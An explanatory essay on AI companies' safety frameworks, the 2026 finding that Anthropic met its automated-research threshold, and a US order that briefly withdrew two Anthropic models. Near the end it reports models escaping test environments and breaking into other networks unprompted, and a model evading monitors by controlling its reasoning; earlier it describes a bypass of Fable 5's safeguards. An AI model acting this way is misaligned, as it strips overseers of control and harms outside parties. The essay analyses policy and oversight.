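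Anthropic said it dropped the commitment mainly because of a collective-action problem. It argued that the danger to the world depends on what every leading developer does, so if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It also doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. RAND had described its level 5 security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

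Anthropic considered defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose. In this respect it behaved more like Congress, which openly exempted saccharin, than like the FDA, which argued that a dye could cause cancer without "inducing" it.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the models' benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. In that case, Anthropic must also describe in the report how it compares with its rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation.

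The same reasoning raised the acceptable risk from 0.5% to 2.5% in the earlier calculation about foreign rivals. Anthropic's rule does not prevent such an increase, but it requires the company to disclose the argument for it.

The policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the new research threshold:

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
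|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument | To delay until it at least matches their overall safety |
| Competitors are close behind, and at least one cannot make a strong argument | No promise to delay |

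A separate promise, to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard of similar cost, does not require delay either. The third row follows from the first two. It is the most likely situation while several companies are close together and there is no established way to make the argument. The companies would then be free to continue because none of them could show its models were safe. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and the policy says it would strongly consider doing so.

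### The dispute over whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it partly by arguing that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If crossing a threshold might force a pause lasting years, staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. He also thought Anthropic could not protect the weights against the best state hackers in the time available unless it stopped or drastically slowed its work, which he did not think it should do.

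He also argued that a company pausing alone would look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He thought nobody could specify in advance when a pause would be wise, because that depends on politics and on what evidence would convince other people. He preferred ambitious but achievable targets. His example was the work on classifiers, which might have stalled if the policy had not pushed many parts of the company to cooperate.

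Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement is persuasive, but the distortion has two possible remedies. A company can remove the burdensome consequence of crossing a threshold, as Anthropic did, or somebody else, such as a licensing authority, can decide whether the model has crossed it.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. They came to see it more favourably after a closer look, especially because the risk reports and the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, make the company more transparent. They also worried less than other critics about the lost commitment, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely and the exception had always made the commitment conditional. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit the constraint than to keep the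 promise and use its exception, which would have given the company a reason to play down how much risk it was adding.

They still objected that other companies might weaken their policies without adopting anything like the risk reports, and that Anthropic continues to set its own goals and judge its own progress. They also argued that if no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should be doing more to get governments to regulate every company.

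Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that it was better to drop the commitment openly than to break it quietly later, but insists that Anthropic broke a promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". In an earlier online exchange, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were. He has also said that people should now put less faith in such policies.

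Mowshowitz also thinks the old exception was much narrower than the new freedom. The exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards when a rival had reached a threshold, or was about to, and Anthropic would therefore add only a little to the danger. Under version 3.0, the company is allowed to reach the threshold first. The text of the two versions supports him. He worries that promises between companies, or between companies and governments, will now be harder to believe, which would make the collective-action problem worse.

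### What counts as twice as fast

Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its policy four times between April and July 2026. The May revision made one part of the threshold for new biological weapons harder to meet and another part easier. A model now has to substitute for a scarce world-class specialist, not just give a team significant help, but the weapon's effects need only be comparable to those of COVID-19, not far worse. Before the July revision, Anthropic had to show the complete risk report to all staff with regular clearance. It can now give them a lightly redacted version, as long as at least 200 employees can see the complete one. The July version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

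The most important revisions concerned AI research. A model meets the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet the threshold through "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, so that the pace seems likely to keep rising.

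Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year:

- Normal progress in one year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold
- Two years of progress in one: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

If compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers must make three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year.

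Researchers' work has to speed up by more than the pace of progress does, because they also need computing power for their experiments. Ajeya Cotra of METR uses a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), where the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by experimental compute. In this model, tripling the pace with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. She estimates the required increase in labour at four to nine times at the start, and perhaps ten times now that researchers have used up the easier ideas.

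Some readers thought that the threshold in version 3.0 might refer to doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic revised the text to clarify that it meant doubling the rate of AI progress. In the same model, doubling productivity would make algorithmic progress √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. With compute growing as before, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, so a threshold based on productivity would have been reached much earlier.

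In July Anthropic ruled out another case. Suppose the pace of progress would have halved without AI, because good ideas were running out, but AI kept it steady. The threshold would not be met, even though the pace was double what it would have been without AI. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace gives little reason to expect one. The exclusion fits that purpose, but a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic wrote that the threshold had proved difficult to define in practice.

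### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

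METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 indicates almost nothing about danger, but it could determine whether a company has to act.

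METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded in November that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The central measurement, an index of many benchmarks, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in that earlier period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

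The result depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Other reasonable methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

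The public cannot check the strongest part of the case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. That is a sensible reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but it would not justify keeping it from a regulator bound to secrecy.

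Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That same week, the company was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that the model had not met it, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day Anthropic amended its filing to say that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both documents can be right, because the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

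Basing the decision on expectations was the more cautious choice. METR's confidence interval runs from well below two to well above it, so a company that held out for conclusive measurements could have waited through several more generations of models.

The consequences were modest. At this threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious research projects on security, central records of all critical development work (which AI searches for signs of trouble), regular alignment assessments, and better internal attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company had already reached the last of these goals on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic must also obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop, and its call for a "strong argument" at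 this level is a recommendation for the industry.

The same finding could have had far greater consequences under the policy Anthropic had replaced nine months earlier. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 kept the definition of the old AI R&D-5 threshold. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause unless it built safeguards that Karnofsky thought it could not build in time. It might instead have used the exception concerning rivals, or it might not have declared the threshold met because the consequences were so great.

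Investors also had reason to expect the company to continue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the original filing, concludes that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The threshold was meant to warn that AI was becoming able to improve AI, which the plan depends on.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

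OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. The company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing one that reaches Critical. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical risks. Like Anthropic two months earlier, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its system had reached the threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution.

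The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. These conditions require more than citing competition, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

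GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to protect against misaligned behavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging research. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group argued that the release had broken the law.

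OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model with High cyber ability could also work independently for long periods. Its tests had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal safety advisers agreed. But the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and had relied on substitute tests.

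OpenAI replied with an inability argument about autonomy, so it did not have to show that it had guarded against misalignment. It treated two similar uncertainties differently. It assumed the model was highly capable at cyberattacks when it could not tell, but when it could not directly measure long-range autonomy, it relied on the substitute tests and concluded that the model lacked it. A regulator could prevent this by specifying who bears the burden of proof on each condition, not only on the main threshold.

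Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework and places alert thresholds below them as a safety margin. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. Later that year it applied extra safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as a precaution, because the model had enough knowledge of biological and other weapons to trigger an early warning.

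An early alert gives a company time to prepare, but it helps only if the company can still measure how far its model is from the critical level. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain critical levels. It also calls for this review before large internal uses of models that could accelerate AI research. The company had earlier warned that whether it adopted such measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

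### Why a law might work differently

The table lists the main decisions and how each company responded:

| Company and date | Situation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It reconsidered its threshold for models that copy themselves | Changed rule |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It could not rule out the biological threshold for Claude Opus 4 | Stronger safeguards and a changed rule |
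| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent might have been High in biology | Stronger safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Two Gemini models gave early warnings | Stronger safeguards and more tests |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex might have been High in cybersecurity | Stronger safeguards against misuse, and a new argument about misalignment |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It found AI R&D-4 increasingly hard to rule out | New argument, then a changed rule |
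| Anthropic, November 2026 | It said it had met its threshold for accelerated research | Stronger safeguards and outside review |

The companies did not pause in any of these cases. They added safeguards most readily when the danger came from users, whom they could block or monitor. When the concern was what the model itself might do, Anthropic replaced the threshold and OpenAI argued that the requirement did not apply.

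A licensing authority might still be able to hold a model back. Anthropic dropped its commitment mainly because rivals would continue without it. A law that bound every developer in the country would remove much of that reason, leaving only foreign competition. A company also cannot rewrite a statute two weeks after finding it difficult to apply, though it can lobby legislators to change it.

A company facing a legal ban would have even more reason to conclude that its model was just below the threshold than one facing only its own policy. The licensing authority would depend on the company's records to check that conclusion, and METR's experience with the August report suggests that the authority should insist on seeing the private version of such reports.

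SB 53 already combines the two systems, because a company writes the framework and the state can enforce it. Enforcement makes a precise promise riskier for the company than a vague one. If a court accepted OpenAI's defence that its wording was ambiguous, other developers would learn that ambiguous wording protects them.

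## The US order that took two models offline in June 2026

No AI company paused when one of its models reached a threshold in the company's own rules. In June 2026, however, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after launch because officials feared that people would misuse them. Both models were back in use within three weeks.

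### From launch to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

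Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. When officials learned of this, they asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. The two sides disagree about what happened next. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and wanted the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

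At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, even those who worked for Anthropic or lived in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

### An export rule used to withdraw a product

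Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for certain transactions. Such letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. The Commerce Department had often used them to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. One, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

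Neither power clearly fitted the case. People who use Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought Commerce lacked this power. The military-intelligence rule also applies only to particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to foreigners from every country.

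The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless considered the order's legal basis plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the suit was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls. Officials therefore could not be sure that a court would uphold another use of the same power.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but denied that the order was "based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre, makes such assessments.

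For 18 days the United States therefore had a licensing rule for two AI models, but nobody had published the standard an application would have to meet.

### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that foreign military intelligence might use the models, but gave Anthropic no details of the problem with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, said the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws.

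Anthropic's main objection was that other models could do the same. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic lists could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

Officials described a much more serious problem. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave users of Fable 5 the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that report was correct, the safeguards separating the public model from the restricted one had failed.

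The public evidence favours Anthropic's account. The company named the models it had tested, and more than 100 cybersecurity specialists objected to the order. But Anthropic chose which results to publish, and the government published none. Anthropic's comparison shows that the outputs in Amazon's report added little danger, but it doesn't cover what else the technique might have produced.

Politics makes the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier that year, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

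Anthropic also warned that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It suspects that no developer can currently make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. If officials had refused to restore any model with a known weakness of this kind, they would have created a de facto moratorium based on the risk of misuse alone, without anyone asking whether the models were aligned.

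### What Anthropic did to get the models back

On the night of the order, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic could not have met this condition by itself.

Lutnick gave different reasons when he relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic and wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. Organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal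 agencies.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the model. If they had been worried about what the model might do on its own, they would have had more reason to restore Fable 5 first.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then three things had changed:

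- Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests.
- CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".
- Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of these two. Commerce could bring the controls back if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed, as Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, explains.

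Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. It is unclear which of these steps Commerce insisted on and which the company volunteered.

A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts would not stop somebody who could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The real danger is probably smaller, because Anthropic can watch for repeated attempts and says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Officials knew the safeguard was imperfect but were able to accept it because testers could measure how often it failed.

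None of the reported terms concerns alignment. There is no sign that Commerce asked for honeypot results, training records or studies of the model's internals. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to ensure alignment across the U.S. Government", but he appears to have meant agreement among government agencies.

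### OpenAI's staged release

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI said publicly that this should not become the normal way to release models. CAISI ran more tests, with OpenAI's technical staff in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

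Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that, according to a source, the government had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official denied this, saying that no such permission "is required or granted", and pointed out that the executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing.

That describes the order correctly, but OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the government shut off its main rival's best models. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. A company that expects a ban if it refuses has little choice. On the day GPT-5.6 reached its first users, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

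### A review process with private rules

The White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models by its deadline of 1 August. Three days later its staff discussed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release, and that only participating companies may see the framework's details. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the framework covers.

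The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models it covered and who could read it. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* concluded from press leaks that the framework did not seem to address many core concerns about AI safety. Outsiders cannot check whether reviewers ask for alignment evidence, or what they do if it is inconclusive.

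Later flagship models were released to the public, and none is known to have been suspended. On 3 September OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks under the company's safety framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the safeguards but does not mention any government clearance.

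OpenAI did offer alignment evidence for Astra. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes get past the company's monitors when testers told it to try. A licensing authority would have had to decide whether the first result outweighed the second. Government reviewers have not published an answer, and may not have considered the question.

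Anthropic's next major versions followed a similar course. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 was available to ordinary subscribers and through three large cloud companies, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Officials may have asked for changes or delays in private, so the lack of a public dispute does not show that the reviews were lenient.

### A quick halt and a quick return

The June order is the clearest evidence that a government can stop the use of a leading model within hours. The US government did not need a new law, a court ruling or proof that anyone had been harmed, and the company obeyed although it thought the decision was wrong.

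The halt was so complete partly because Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones. Lutnick had restricted only foreigners, so a company that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving American customers under the same order. Anthropic's American employees could still use the models, so the order did not stop the company's research. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have withdrawn the models at all.

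The models' quick return might suggest that officials gave in to pressure. Security specialists said the ban was hampering their defensive work, and foreign politicians questioned whether their countries could rely on American AI. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Five senators wrote in a letter of 3 August, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), that a blacklisted Chinese AI lab's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. This pressure built up in under three weeks, whereas California's halt on nuclear plants has lasted 50 years.

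However, a short suspension does not prove that officials lowered their standard. Anthropic had repaired the fault that Amazon reported, and that may have been enough to meet it. Better evidence for a change is that the official's first condition, stronger government systems, does not appear among the reported reasons for lifting the controls. But that condition came from one unnamed official on the night of the order, and may never have been government policy. Nobody outside the talks knows what the standard was on 12 June, so outsiders cannot show whether Anthropic met it or Commerce relaxed it.

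The senators asked the administration to publish its criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions, and to explain how a company could appeal. The Atlantic Council's commentary proposes that officials make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before they suspend a model that the public is using. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. The requirement to find ongoing harm is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, which cover harm that has not yet happened. It would have made the June order easier to challenge, but it would also protect the test-case model from suspension, because that model has harmed nobody.

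### Why misalignment would be harder to handle

In June, Amazon's researchers could show officials the technique, Anthropic could train a classifier to block it, and CAISI could try the technique again. With a misaligned model, officials might have no such demonstration to act on. The test-case model has never misbehaved in a test, so its developer has no specific fault to repair. If it did misbehave once and then passed after retraining, it might only have learned to recognise the test.

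Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score how serious a bypass is. The draft criteria are how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. These criteria are useful to a regulator, but they apply only to human attackers and would not help an official decide whether a model has goals of its own that conflict with its developer's.

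In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into the network of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins by its own models. The senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive" about such abilities, but the government issued no public order like the one in June. Officials may have thought a suspension pointless because the incidents had happened during tests and were already over. They may also have been less willing to act on misalignment than on misuse, but there are too few incidents to tell which explanation is right.

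The ability to act within hours also helps only if somebody notices the problem. The government learned of the way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of the launch. But in a letter to Anthropic, members of the U.S. House of Representatives raised the possibility that the company had gone months without detecting its models' break-ins.
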